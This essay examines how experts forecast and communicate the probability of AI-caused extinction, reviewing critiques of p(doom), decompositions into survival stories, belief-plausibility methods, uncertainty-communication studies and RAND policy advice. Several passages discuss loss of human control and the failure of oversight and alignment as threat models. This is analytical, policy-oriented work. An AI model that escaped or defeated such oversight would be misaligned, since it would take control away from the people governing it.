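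Car insurers can estimate risk well from past cases. Choosing a different set of drivers as the reference class might change an estimate by 20%, which insurers can tolerate. The choice matters more in politics. No country had left the euro by 2015, so a Greek exit had no exact precedent, but Tetlock pointed out that forecasters could treat it as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. For extinction caused by AI, forecasters have tried using the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these helps forecasters judge whether people will build AI far more capable than themselves, or lose control of it.

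A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has observed an asteroid impact large enough to cause a global catastrophe, but astronomers have observed thousands of small ones and can extrapolate from the relation between asteroid size and impact frequency. Data from nuclear tests help them calculate how large an impact would have to be to fill the sky with dust and ruin harvests worldwide. No accepted theory supports a similar estimate for AI, where the unknowns are technical progress and how people will govern the technology. Cotra's biological anchors, even if correct, would only help estimate when powerful AI will arrive, not whether people would lose control of it.

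That leaves judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". The estimates in the 2022 tournament differed by orders of magnitude, and no realistic track record could show whose were better. The participants' written reasons contained few quantitative models. Some participants speculated that an AI might accidentally kill everyone by cooling the planet to make computers run faster.

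Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who expect AI to change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Averaging their estimates would not remove a shared bias. Such a bias is plausible, but Narayanan and Kapoor don't measure it, and researchers whose careers depend on AI also have reasons to play down the danger.

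Any cost-benefit analysis depends heavily on the estimated probability of extinction. With 8 billion people alive, a 1% chance means 80 million expected deaths, and a 0.01% chance means 800,000. The higher figure could justify stopping AI development, but Narayanan and Kapoor think it would be very unwise to do that based on a guess.

### The duty to explain

Someone who predicts the winner of a horse race doesn't have to explain the prediction, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a government does if it uses a prediction to restrict people's freedom. In a liberal democracy, they argue, a government should not limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Their example is a restriction on open AI models, which anyone can download and modify. The restriction would burden the people and companies that benefit from these models, and they could fairly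 ask why a speculative risk justifies it.

This argument for the explanatory view holds even if the forecast is right. Even if a superforecaster had an excellent record on such questions, the government would still need reasons to give to the people it restricts, so better scoring would not rebut the argument.

But the people an AI disaster would harm could demand the same of a government that allowed the technology. As Broadbent says of public health campaigns, people exposed to a risk may never have agreed to it. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of evidence on whoever wants to restrict AI. That may be right, but it is a claim about liberty, and people who think developers should have to show that their products are safe will not accept it.

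*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares the situation to NASA's 1986 launch of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which went ahead against the advice of engineers who feared it would explode. The engineers had no large trials to draw on either. Risk managers often have to work with rough and disputed expert estimates, because doing nothing is also a choice. However, the engineers had much more evidence than forecasters of an AI catastrophe do. They had seen damaged seals on earlier flights and knew that cold made the rubber less flexible, so they could explain why this launch was dangerous.

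### What a stated probability is good for

Forecasters reply that their critics also make forecasts, but in vaguer words. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that help "even if the risk is negligible", and a reader could take "negligible" to mean 1% or one in a billion. Writing down a number makes it possible to check whether a person's beliefs are consistent.

Suppose that Ann puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in a million and Ben puts it at 10%. They both consider a nearer event, an AI-assisted cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day. Ann gives this a 1% chance and Ben gives it 80%. If the attack happens, there is a limit to how far each can raise their estimate of a catastrophe:

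P(catastrophe given attack) ≤ P(catastrophe) / P(attack).

This holds because an attack and a catastrophe together can't be more likely than a catastrophe alone. After an attack, Ann's estimate can be at most one in 10,000, and Ben's at most 12.5%. If Ann says that the attack would raise her estimate to one in a thousand, her numbers are inconsistent, and she has to change at least one of them. If she had only called the risk "negligible", nobody could have pointed out the inconsistency.

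Numbers also allow people to hold forecasters to account. If the attack happens, it favours Ben's forecast over Ann's by 80 to 1, and if it doesn't, it favours Ann's by about 5 to 1. Either result would be a reason to trust one of them more about cyberattacks, but a weaker reason to trust that person about extinction, because skill on near-term questions may not carry over.

A series of probabilities can also show how the evidence is changing. On Metaculus, the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, less than two weeks before the invasion. At the time, some news outlets were still publishing articles saying it would not happen. But the forecasters were getting new evidence almost daily, and Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that evidence about human extinction from AI arrives in the same way.

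The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Narayanan and Kapoor support forecasts of AI milestones, such as effects on jobs, and praise the tournament for publishing its participants' reasons. They object to the last step, turning a list of things to watch for into a probability of extinction that a government acts on.

### Which future does the number describe?

A reader's comment on Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, argues that policymakers need to know what effect a policy would have, and that they cannot learn this from a single p(doom). Astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids as if nobody would try to deflect one, and climate scientists can describe a future without any effort to cut emissions. AI has no such clear baseline, because companies already try to make their products controllable in order to sell them.

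Suppose a forecaster thinks the risk is 10% without new safety rules and 2% with them, and gives the rules an even chance of passing, so her overall estimate is 6%. Another forecaster also says 6% but thinks the rules would make no difference. Only the first has a reason to support the rules, but both publish the same number. This is again the distinction between a forecast and a projection, and the remedy is to ask forecasters for a separate probability under each policy. Those probabilities would be no easier to justify, but officials could use them to judge whether a policy would reduce the risk.

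### What each side would have governments do

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates, and procedures that let governments respond faster to new evidence. They reject restrictions on AI development as unnecessary and likely to increase the risk. Several readers objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how anyone can be confident that restrictions would raise it. One reader added that a policy should help whether the risk turns out to be high or negligible.

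Comparing the risk under two policies may be easier than estimating the risk under either one, just as someone can know that seat belts make driving safer without knowing the chance of a crash. But the comparison still needs its own evidence.

Narayanan and Kapoor have since tried to supply an argument for it. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) sets out their view that AI will transform society slowly, like earlier technologies. They give no probabilities, but they call for governments to treat reducing uncertainty as a goal in itself and to prepare for catastrophes mainly through resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. A summary, Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), lists four kinds of measures:

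- protecting democratic institutions and civil society,
- building the technical and policy skills that defences will need,
- taking steps that help however AI develops,
- taking steps that assume people will keep control of AI.

The last item doesn't fit the 2024 recommendation, because a measure that assumes people will keep control is not a precaution against losing it.

Their 2026 Knight First Amendment Institute paper, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, goes further, arguing that preventing the spread of powerful AI is a brittle strategy because it depends on a single chokepoint, whereas resilience spreads defences across society. It also warns that governments that neglect resilience may be forced into drastic measures that cost more and achieve less.

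At the other extreme, Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026) calls for an international ban on developing more powerful AI. It says that extinction could be more likely than not, and that resilience is worthless if everyone is dead. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* makes a more modest argument that doesn't depend on a particular probability. It says that people who confidently dismiss the risk must either believe it is negligible or be willing to ignore one that isn't, and that neither position is reasonable.

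Neither resilience nor a ban does well in every case. Better hospitals and more secure computer networks would be worth having even if AI never caused a catastrophe, and they would limit the damage from criminals who misuse it. But they might be of little use against an AI that nobody could control. A ban might prevent that outcome, but it would mean giving up very large benefits even if the danger were small.

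### Building the estimate from parts

If no theory of AI risk exists, researchers can still break the question into smaller ones. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne describe four ways in which humanity might survive: AI never becomes extremely powerful for technical reasons, people ban the research, powerful AI has goals that don't lead it to destroy humanity, or people detect and disable any AI that does. The philosophers call these technical plateau, cultural plateau, alignment and oversight. A catastrophe requires all four to fail, so

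P(doom) = P(T fails) × P(C fails, given that T failed) × P(A fails, given that both failed) × P(O fails, given that all three failed).

If each of the four has a 50% chance of failing once the earlier ones have failed, the risk is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. Disagreements about these chances compound, so an optimist who puts each at 10% gets a risk of 0.01%, while a pessimist who puts each at 90% gets about 66%.

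Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, argues that someone with no information should not settle on 6.25%. The best way to oversee a very powerful AI may be to use another AI, which works only if people have managed to align one. Suppose that half the chance of successful oversight comes from methods of this kind. Once alignment has failed, those methods are gone, so oversight has a 25% chance of working instead of 50%, and the risk is

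0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 9.4%.

Grossi then adds a third kind of oversight, which depends on a successful ban and so has also failed by this stage. Only a third of the original 50% is left, and the risk becomes 10.4%. (He describes the first increase, from 6.25% to 9.4%, as roughly a third, but it is a half.)

Grossi concludes that the risk is significantly higher than the simple model suggests. It seems safer to conclude that the estimate is a poor guide to policy, because it depends on how finely someone divides the possibilities. The figure rose from 6.25% to 10.4% without any new evidence about AI, only because he divided one possibility into three. The original 50% for oversight was also already meant to apply after alignment had failed, so someone who considered this when choosing it has no reason to lower it.

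The estimate can just as easily fall, because nobody knows whether the four survival stories are the only ones. If a fifth story, "something else saves us", has a 50% chance of failing, the risk halves to about 3.1%. If "something else" is really four separate possibilities, each with a 50% chance of failing, the risk drops to 0.39%. Grossi says there is no sensible basis for any number here, or even a range, so forecasters should state the risk only on the assumption that they have or haven't missed something.

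The philosopher Leonard Dung made a similar point, and Cappelen and colleagues accept that their method in principle gives an upper bound, but they doubt that it is far too high. They compare it to estimating whether a friend will come to a party by listing illness, a better invitation and a missing babysitter. The list might be incomplete, but the friend probably won't stay away for a reason that isn't on it. People can judge this because they have seen others miss parties, but nobody has seen what happens to a species when machines more capable than itself arrive, so Narayanan and Kapoor's objection about reference classes applies here too. The result is also an upper bound only if the four probabilities are right.

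Grossi's other criticism, which matters more for policy, is that the model treats the layers as fixed, when an attempt to strengthen one may weaken another. He suggests that money for nuclear research dried up after accidents such as Chernobyl, leaving the world with older and less safe reactors. Similarly, a failed attempt to ban AI research might leave people with outdated methods of oversight when a powerful system appeared. This is one way restrictions could backfire, as Narayanan and Kapoor claim they could, though Grossi offers it as a scenario and not as evidence that they would.

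Even a model with doubtful numbers can help people see where they disagree. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* describes a long dispute in California over disused offshore oil platforms. After analysts introduced an explicit model, 20 of the 22 organisations involved agreed on a plan. Analysts of catastrophic AI risk seldom use such models. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, they mostly convey uncertainty by telling stories or comparing scenarios, which makes their work hard to use for setting risk thresholds or choosing between policies. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) recommends tracing the causal steps from a hazard to a harm and estimating how likely each scenario is, though it expects much to remain unknown.

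### Belief and plausibility

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes that experts report their ignorance directly instead of hiding it inside a probability. He starts with a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. Three questions about the next roll then have different answers.

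- How strong is the evidence for a star? One side in six certainly has one, so the *belief* in a star is 1/6.
- How far does the evidence leave a star open? Two sides certainly have none, so the *plausibility* of a star is 4/6.
- How likely is a star? One of the three visible sides has one, so a reasonable estimate of the probability is 1/3.

The third answer assumes that the hidden sides resemble the visible ones. Someone who gave each hidden side an even chance of having a star would answer 5/12. Belief and plausibility require neither assumption.

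Lohn writes an expert's assessment of AI risk as a triplet [C, N, I], where C is the certainty that a catastrophe will happen, N is the certainty that it won't, and I is ignorance. They add up to 1, and

belief = C, plausibility = 1 − N = C + I.

For the die, the triplet is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. N isn't simply 1 − C. If a witness who is 80% reliable accuses Colonel Mustard of murder, the belief in his guilt is 0.8, but the belief in his innocence is zero, not 0.2, because an unreliable accusation is no evidence that he didn't do it.

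Lohn applies this to a study in which a group worried about AI put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 25% and a group of sceptics put it at 0.1%. He converts a triplet into a probability using C/(C + N). The worried group's 25% could then mean [0.25, 0.75, 0], a confident judgement that extinction is unlikely, or [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], an admission of almost complete ignorance. The two groups could even have the same belief in a catastrophe and differ only in how much evidence they see against one, since [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] gives 25% and [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] gives 0.1%. But the groups' reasons suggest that they disagreed about the evidence for a catastrophe as well as the evidence against it. The worried group cited cases of more intelligent species wiping out less intelligent ones, while the sceptics said that sweeping changes tend to be slow.

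The formula for converting triplets to probabilities works badly when ignorance is high. If an expert has very little evidence for a catastrophe and none against it, say [0.001, 0, 0.999], the formula gives a probability of 100%. It is better to report the triplet itself. Lohn's practical advice doesn't need the formula. He recommends that officials keep asking for probabilities, but also ask separately how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and against one.

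### Combining two experts

Suppose one expert gives [0.2, 0.1, 0.7] and another gives [0.05, 0.6, 0.35]. Dempster's rule, from the statistician Arthur Dempster, combines the two assessments by multiplying each part of one by each part of the other.

| | Second: catastrophe, 0.05 | Second: no catastrophe, 0.6 | Second: ignorance, 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First: catastrophe, 0.2** | 0.01 (catastrophe) | 0.12 (conflict) | 0.07 (catastrophe) |
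| **First: no catastrophe, 0.1** | 0.005 (conflict) | 0.06 (no catastrophe) | 0.035 (no catastrophe) |
| **First: ignorance, 0.7** | 0.035 (catastrophe) | 0.42 (no catastrophe) | 0.245 (ignorance) |

Each product counts toward the other expert's view if one expert is ignorant, and as conflict if the two contradict each other. The conflict totals 0.12 + 0.005 = 0.125. The remaining products add up to 0.115 for a catastrophe, 0.515 against and 0.245 for ignorance. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and divides these sums by 1 − 0.125 = 0.875 so that they total 1. The result is about [0.13, 0.59, 0.28], so the belief in a catastrophe is 0.13 and its plausibility is 0.41.

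Lohn describes two alternatives. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance instead of discarding it. Logarithmic pooling is for experts who have interpreted the same evidence differently. With two experts of equal weight, it multiplies the matching parts of their estimates, takes the square root of each product and rescales the results to add up to 1.

| Assessment | Belief | Certainty against | Ignorance | Plausibility |
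|---|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Second expert | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.35 | 0.4 |
| Dempster's rule | 0.131 | 0.589 | 0.280 | 0.411 |
| Yager's rule | 0.115 | 0.515 | 0.370 | 0.485 |
| Logarithmic pooling | 0.119 | 0.292 | 0.589 | 0.708 |

Belief varies little between methods, but plausibility ranges from 0.41 to 0.71. Analysts therefore have to decide how independent the experts are before they can interpret the result.

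### Problems with the method

Dempster's rule assumes independent sources. Combining the first expert's assessment with an exact copy of itself raises her belief in a catastrophe from 0.2 to 0.33 and lowers her ignorance from 0.7 to 0.51, though the copy adds no evidence. Most experts on AI risk have read the same arguments and many know one another, so pooling their assessments is usually more appropriate, although the result is less certain.

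Dempster's rule gives strange results when sources conflict sharply. In an example by the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh, one doctor is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis, and another is 99% sure that it is concussion. Each gives the remaining 1% to a brain tumour. Dempster's rule discards all the conflict, which makes the tumour certain even though both doctors thought it very unlikely. Yager's rule would give a result of almost total ignorance, which is closer to what a sensible person would say. Lohn acknowledges that such paradoxes, and the lack of a single best rule, are an important shortcoming.

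Lohn also does not say how an official should act on the result. Suppose that an expensive safeguard is worth buying only if the chance of a catastrophe is above 20%. A belief of 0.13 and a plausibility of 0.41 fall on either side of that threshold. The official could use a rule such as minimax regret, but that rule needs a range of probabilities, and Lohn warns that belief and plausibility are not always limits on a probability once an analyst has combined the views of experts who disagree. Plausibility alone is a poor guide to priorities, because any disaster that nobody has investigated has the triplet [0, 0, 1] and is fully plausible. Lohn expects that high plausibilities for AI risks may lead governments to act more aggressively. Narayanan and Kapoor would presumably be alarmed by that, since plausibility rises with ignorance and not with evidence of danger.

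Lohn concedes that experts will find belief and plausibility as hard to estimate as probability. He proposes the change mainly to help people describe the risk more clearly, rather than to improve accuracy. His two extra questions bring experts closer to meeting the duty to explain, because it is hard to rate the strength of the evidence against a catastrophe without saying what that evidence is. An official could publish the answers for others to dispute, and might not need the numbers.

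## How AI forecasts should be stated and used

Even a careful forecast can mislead officials if they misunderstand a word such as "likely" or focus on the end of a range that suits them. Psychologists have studied such misreadings for decades, mainly using climate projections, intelligence reports and official statistics. None of the experiments described here used AI forecasts, so some of the results may not apply to them.

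### Do ranges reduce trust?

Forecasters often leave out uncertainty because they fear that people will trust them less. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments that tested this fear with 5,780 people in the UK. In the first, participants read about unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. One group saw only a figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Another also saw a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and a third read that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". On a scale from 1 to 7, average trust in the figure was 4.52 for the figure alone, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the wording.

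The difference between 4.52 and 4.31 could have been due to chance. When the researchers pooled four experiments, ranges did lower trust in the figure, but only by 0.15 standard deviations, compared with 0.55 for the sentence. Ranges had almost no effect on trust in the people who produced the figure. The fifth experiment took place on the BBC News website, where 1,531 readers saw one of three versions of a real article on unemployment. Readers who saw a range considered the unemployment rate less certain, but trusted it and the statisticians as much as other readers did. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) found much the same with COVID-19 statistics and 10,519 people.

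These averages can hide disagreement. According to the review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, earlier studies found that a range made the source seem honest and competent to 25% to 49% of people, but dishonest and incompetent to 8% to 20%.

AI forecasts usually have much wider ranges than unemployment figures, but van der Bles and colleagues also tested a wide range for unemployment. They told readers that unemployment had fallen by 116,000, with a range of 17,000 to 215,000. The upper end is about 13 times the lower, a slightly larger ratio than in METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6. Trust in the figure did not clearly fall when readers saw both the central figure and the range, but it did fall when they saw only the range. An AI forecaster who has a defensible central estimate should therefore give it along with the range.

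The experiments all concerned present or past facts, and van der Bles and colleagues acknowledge that people may find uncertainty about the future harder to accept. Halving or doubling the width of a range made no significant difference to how uncertain people thought the figure was. A forecaster who moves from "2030 to 2035" to "2028 to 2045" should therefore say in words that the uncertainty has grown.

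### What readers take "likely" to mean

The IPCC gives its probability terms fixed definitions, such as a chance above 90% for "very likely" and below 33% for "unlikely". Budescu, Por and colleagues, in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, tested whether the public reads the terms that way, using 25 samples from 24 countries. Participants read eight sentences from IPCC reports and estimated the probability each was meant to convey. Budescu (2016), in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, says that in every sample people gave figures closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, even though they could look at its table of definitions.

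A second group saw the numbers beside each term, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". Their estimates were closer to the definitions and varied less between languages. But even with the numbers, only 40% of people gave estimates that matched the definitions, according to Verma, Howgego and Padma, who reported on the study for SciDev.Net. Budescu suggested to the reporters that some readers had let their views of climate change influence their answers.

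He also wants the IPCC to change its definitions to match everyday usage. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, built such definitions from Americans' answers about what the terms normally mean. Around 40% of British and Australian readers' estimates fitted the new definitions, compared with 26% for the IPCC's. Part of this improvement is automatic, because the new definitions of "very likely" and "very unlikely" cover wider ranges and capture more answers.

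This research probably applies more directly to AI forecasts than the research on trust does, because many of the IPCC's sentences are forecasts and AI forecasters use the same words. It is a good reason to put a number beside every "likely". Without one, readers will supply their own numbers, which will probably differ.

### How climate negotiators used a forecast

Officials may read forecasts differently from the public. For *COP21 climate negotiators' responses to climate model forecasts*, Bosetti, Weber and colleagues interviewed 217 policymakers at COP21, the 2015 climate conference in Paris. More than half were active negotiators. The researchers first asked how likely warming by 2100 was to be below 2°C, 2–3°C, 3–4°C or above 4°C. They then showed the policymakers projections from 30 climate models for one path of future emissions and asked for the probabilities again, assuming emissions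 followed that path.

Only 19% of the policymakers adopted the models' results almost exactly. Another 61% moved towards them, but on average the policymakers stayed closer to their own first estimates than to the models' results. Business students who had trained for a mock negotiation started from similar estimates and moved further towards the models' results.

Each policymaker saw the projections in one of three formats. All had a box showing the middle 90% of the models' results, with a line at the average. The first showed only this box, the second added a dot for each model outside it, and the third added a dot for every model. The third format moved policymakers' estimates closest to the models', except for warming above 4°C. The format made no significant difference to the students, so a forecaster who wants to inform ministers should test charts on them rather than on students.

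Bosetti and colleagues measured influence, not accuracy. A policymaker who knew of weaknesses in the models may have had good reason to move only part of the way toward their forecasts. Katzav and colleagues would object to treating the spread of 30 models as a probability distribution at all. Showing each forecast as a separate dot can also exaggerate the evidence. If an AI forecaster plots 20 experts' dates this way, readers will see real disagreement that an average would hide, but they may also assume that the experts reached their dates independently.

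Only 18% of the policymakers gave four probabilities that added up to 100%. This result was incidental, but it is a reason for caution when asking officials or experts for elaborate estimates. People who find that task difficult may not do better with belief and plausibility.

### Seeing what one wants in a range

Readers cannot tell from a range of 2030 to 2060 whether dates near the middle are more likely than dates near the ends. Dieckmann, Peters and Gregory (2015), in *At Home on the Range*, found that people make very different assumptions about this. In the two studies behind *Seeing what you want to see*, people's motives and worldviews affected which values in an ambiguous range they thought most likely. The effect persisted among people who were good with numbers, but was weaker when the researchers made the correct interpretation clear.

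This seems to conflict with van der Bles and colleagues, who found that people with positive and negative attitudes to immigration reacted the same way to uncertainty in migration figures. But they asked how much people trusted the figure, not which part of the range people believed. They also gave a central figure with each range, which may have left readers less room to choose their own.

The risk that people will draw different conclusions from the same forecast range is probably greater for AI. An investor and a campaigner for a ban can both accept "2030 to 2060" and then plan for opposite ends of it. Forecasters can reduce this risk by saying how the probability is spread over the range, or that they don't know.

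Forecasters have their own reasons to like ranges. In *The Effects of Presenting Imprecise Probabilities in Intelligence Forecasts*, Dieckmann, Mauro and Slovic (2010) had people read mock intelligence forecasts that gave a probability as either a single number or a range. When people judged a forecast in hindsight, they tended to blame the forecaster less and find the source more credible if it had given a range. That may be fair to a forecaster who was honestly unsure, but it also rewards one who widens a range to avoid blame.

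### RAND's advice on AGI forecasts

Official and research bodies have begun to advise governments on what to do with AI forecasts. The second edition of the International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio and colleagues published in February 2026, describes a range of possible trajectories to 2030, from a slowdown to a sharp acceleration, instead of making one forecast. Sarma and colleagues note that the first edition needed two updates within a year because AI capabilities advanced too fast for its annual schedule.

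In a report for RAND, Sarma and colleagues advise governments to use AGI forecasts to build scenarios. They want officials to prepare for the early arrival of AGI the way defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan, without first agreeing on how likely it is. They also want forecasters to say how their dates would change under different policies, because a single probability doesn't show a policy's effect.

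RAND suggests different timing for different policies:

- Governments should base security measures on what AI systems can demonstrably do, even before companies release them.
- They should support research and training continuously, whatever the latest forecast says.
- They can base help for workers on observed job losses, but should set up the necessary programmes in advance.

The report also rates six signals that people use to judge when AGI might arrive.

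| Signal | RAND's rating | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Trends in computing power | High | Computing power is necessary for AGI but not sufficient |
| Investment | High | Markets can be wrong |
| Forecasts moving to earlier dates | High | Definitions differ and the forecasters are not a neutral sample |
| Scaling laws continuing to hold | Medium | New methods may break them |
| Specific dates | Low | No record, and very sensitive to assumptions |
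| Economic effects | Low | No agreement on how fast AI will spread |

The ratings measure how consistent and independent each signal is, not how well it predicts a date. RAND does not claim that computing power is a good guide to when AGI will arrive, though a reader could easily take "high" to mean that. The high rating for earlier dates is the hardest to defend, because surveys, forecasting platforms and computing models mostly respond to the same news.

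RAND says governments should also decide in advance what would make them reconsider. Its examples are AI systems completing several-week software projects on their own, and AI automating more than half of AI research. Both would be hard to observe, because the tasks METR uses to measure time horizons are too short to test for the first, and AI companies keep most of the data on their own research private.

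A later chapter, however, warns against treating such events as "trip wires" that set off an automatic response, because AI systems have already passed professional exams and mastered tests designed to stay difficult for years without any dramatic change in policy. People also dispute what a milestone means once it has happened. The two pieces of advice are compatible if a trigger commits a government only to hold a review by a fixed date. A review would be less likely than an automatic response to cause a rash decision based on one flawed test, though it could also lead to no action.

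### Do scenarios need probabilities?

Critics of scenario planning object that an official cannot tell from a list of scenarios which one to spend money on. RAND's main answer is to look first for measures that help in every scenario, such as training government staff to evaluate AI systems. Robust decision making has the same aim. But no government can afford every useful measure, and some measures help in only one scenario.

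Suppose a government can afford one of two programmes. One would prevent a loss of 100 if AI progress is fast, and the other would prevent a loss of 40 if it is slow. If *p* is the chance of fast progress, the first programme is better when

100p > 40(1 − p),

or when *p* is above about 29%. People who say 40% and 80% can therefore agree on the first programme, but "both scenarios are plausible" is no help. Planners who refuse to discuss probabilities may end up preparing for whichever scenario is more vivid. They have also already made a rough judgement of probability by deciding which scenarios are plausible enough to include.

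The objection is weaker when the losses are very unequal. If the loss from fast progress were 10,000 instead of 100, the first programme would be better whenever *p* is above 0.4%. Yet the same reasoning can justify almost any precaution against a large enough disaster, as RAND itself warns. Money spent on an unlikely danger is not available for other problems, and badly designed rules may protect large companies from smaller competitors.

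### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast is reflexive if publishing it can change what happens. Forecasts about people can be reflexive because people, unlike the weather, respond to them. In 1965 the engineer Gordon Moore observed that the number of components on a computer chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he changed his forecast to every two years. Chip makers began to plan around what became known as Moore's law, and in 1994 the US industry association used it as the baseline for a shared plan of research and investment. Moore later called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", since every company expected to fall behind if it did not match the predicted pace.

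The accuracy of Moore's law is weaker evidence for extending trend lines than it looks. The forecast came true partly because engineers worked to meet it, though they still had to solve the physical problems and could have failed.

Forecasts can also prevent what they predict. Suppose that an AI disaster has a 40% chance if nobody publishes a forecast, and that a published probability of *a* leads to precautions that reduce the chance to

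0.4 − 0.5a.

If publishing a forecast of a changes an event's chance to 0.4 − 0.5a, then publishing 40% lowers the chance to 20%, and publishing 20% lowers it to 30%. Only a forecast of about 27% matches the chance that results from publishing it.

A rule that triggers action automatically when a forecast reaches a threshold can make an accurate forecast impossible. If the government acts only when the published chance of an event is at least 25%, and its action cuts the chance from 40% to 10%, any forecast of 25% or more leads to a chance of 10%, and any lower forecast leads to 40%. Forecasters can avoid this by publishing two conditional probabilities, 40% without action and 10% with it, which are right whatever the government does. This is another argument for RAND's advice on conditional forecasts.

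It is disputed whether forecasts of when AGI will arrive affect when it does. Sarma and colleagues suggest that forecasts of early AGI may attract money and talent, which would bring it sooner, or provoke rules that delay it. Both effects are plausible, but Sarma and colleagues don't measure either. Investment and forecasts could also rise together because both respond to better AI systems, and a company that sees its own products improving may spend more without being persuaded by a forecast. Researchers could start by asking investors and officials which forecasts changed their decisions. Until someone does this work, forecasters have no good basis for adjusting a date to account for the forecast's influence, but they should say who paid for the forecast and whether the funder gains if people believe it.

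### Seven rules for reporting a forecast

The experiments, together with the record of past forecasts, support seven rules. Nobody has tested them as a set.

1. Define the outcome and say how people will decide whether it has happened. Sarma and colleagues report that different wordings of the same question can move the median date for AGI by 10 to 15 years. A test score also needs protection against leaked answers. In one study, GPT-4 could guess a missing answer option in MMLU questions 57% of the time, possibly because it had seen the test during training.
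2. State the date by which the outcome should happen. "A 10% risk from AI" could refer to this decade or to all of the future, and a good record over one year is weak evidence about forecasts for 20.
3. Separate the measured trend from the assumed mechanism. Readers of *AI 2027* needed to know that METR had measured the doubling of time horizons, while the forecasters had assumed that the doublings would speed up.
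4. Show how the answer changes with the main assumptions, including policy. A reader who saw only a median from the AI Futures Project's newer model could not have guessed how much it depended on one parameter.
5. Give a probability if people will be able to score it, and otherwise a range. Scoring rules reward honest probabilities but not honest ranges of probabilities. Put numbers beside words such as "likely", and say which parts of a range are more probable or that nobody knows.
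6. Say what would change the forecast. This gives others something to check before the final date, as Douglas asks of explanations, and it makes it harder to explain away a failure.
7. Publish past forecasts with their scores. When Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions about AI timelines, they could not tell experts' predictions from those of non-experts or from past failures. Scores may also help forecasters improve. In Steinhardt's experiment, machine learning researchers were better calibrated in the second year, though superforecasters went on underestimating progress.

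Following the fifth rule strictly would exclude some useful numbers. A probability of extinction by 2100 can't be scored in time, but it can still show that someone's beliefs are inconsistent. Forecasters who publish one should label it a personal judgement and keep it separate from their scored forecasts.

### The rules applied to a survey of AI researchers

In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues asked more than 2,700 AI researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Readers are likely to see the result in a headline such as "AI experts expect human-level AI by 2047". The table compares that headline with the rules.

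| Rule | What the headline gives | What it should add |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | "Human-level AI" | The survey's definition, and who would judge "every task" |
| Date | 2047 | That this is the date with a 50% chance, and that the chance by 2027 was 10% |
| Trend and mechanism | Neither | That the date combines personal judgements and does not come from a measured trend |
| Assumptions | None | That nothing seriously disrupts science, and that the similar-sounding question on full automation of labour got a much later date |
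| Probability or range | One date | The spread of the researchers' answers |
| What would change it | Nothing | Which results would lead respondents to move their dates |
| Past forecasts | None | That the same question produced 2060 a year earlier |

A fairer short version would be: "In 2023, AI researchers' combined answers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. A year earlier the date was 2060, and rewording the question can shift it by 10 to 15 years." This is longer but still short enough for a news story, and it would give an official reason not to build a 20-year plan around one date.

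The survey's designers can supply most of what is missing from their data by scoring its forecasts of nearer milestones. The researchers gave at least a 50% chance to each of three milestones by 2028. AI would be able to build a payment processing website from scratch, write a song that people could not tell from a popular musician's new one, and download and fine-tune a language model without help. If the designers appoint judges for these milestones now and publish the results, the next survey could report its respondents' record beside their date for human-level AI. The designers can't score the 2047 forecast for human-level AI, and the 10% chance by 2027 will reveal little, since a forecaster who said 10% and one who said 1% would both expect nothing to happen by then.
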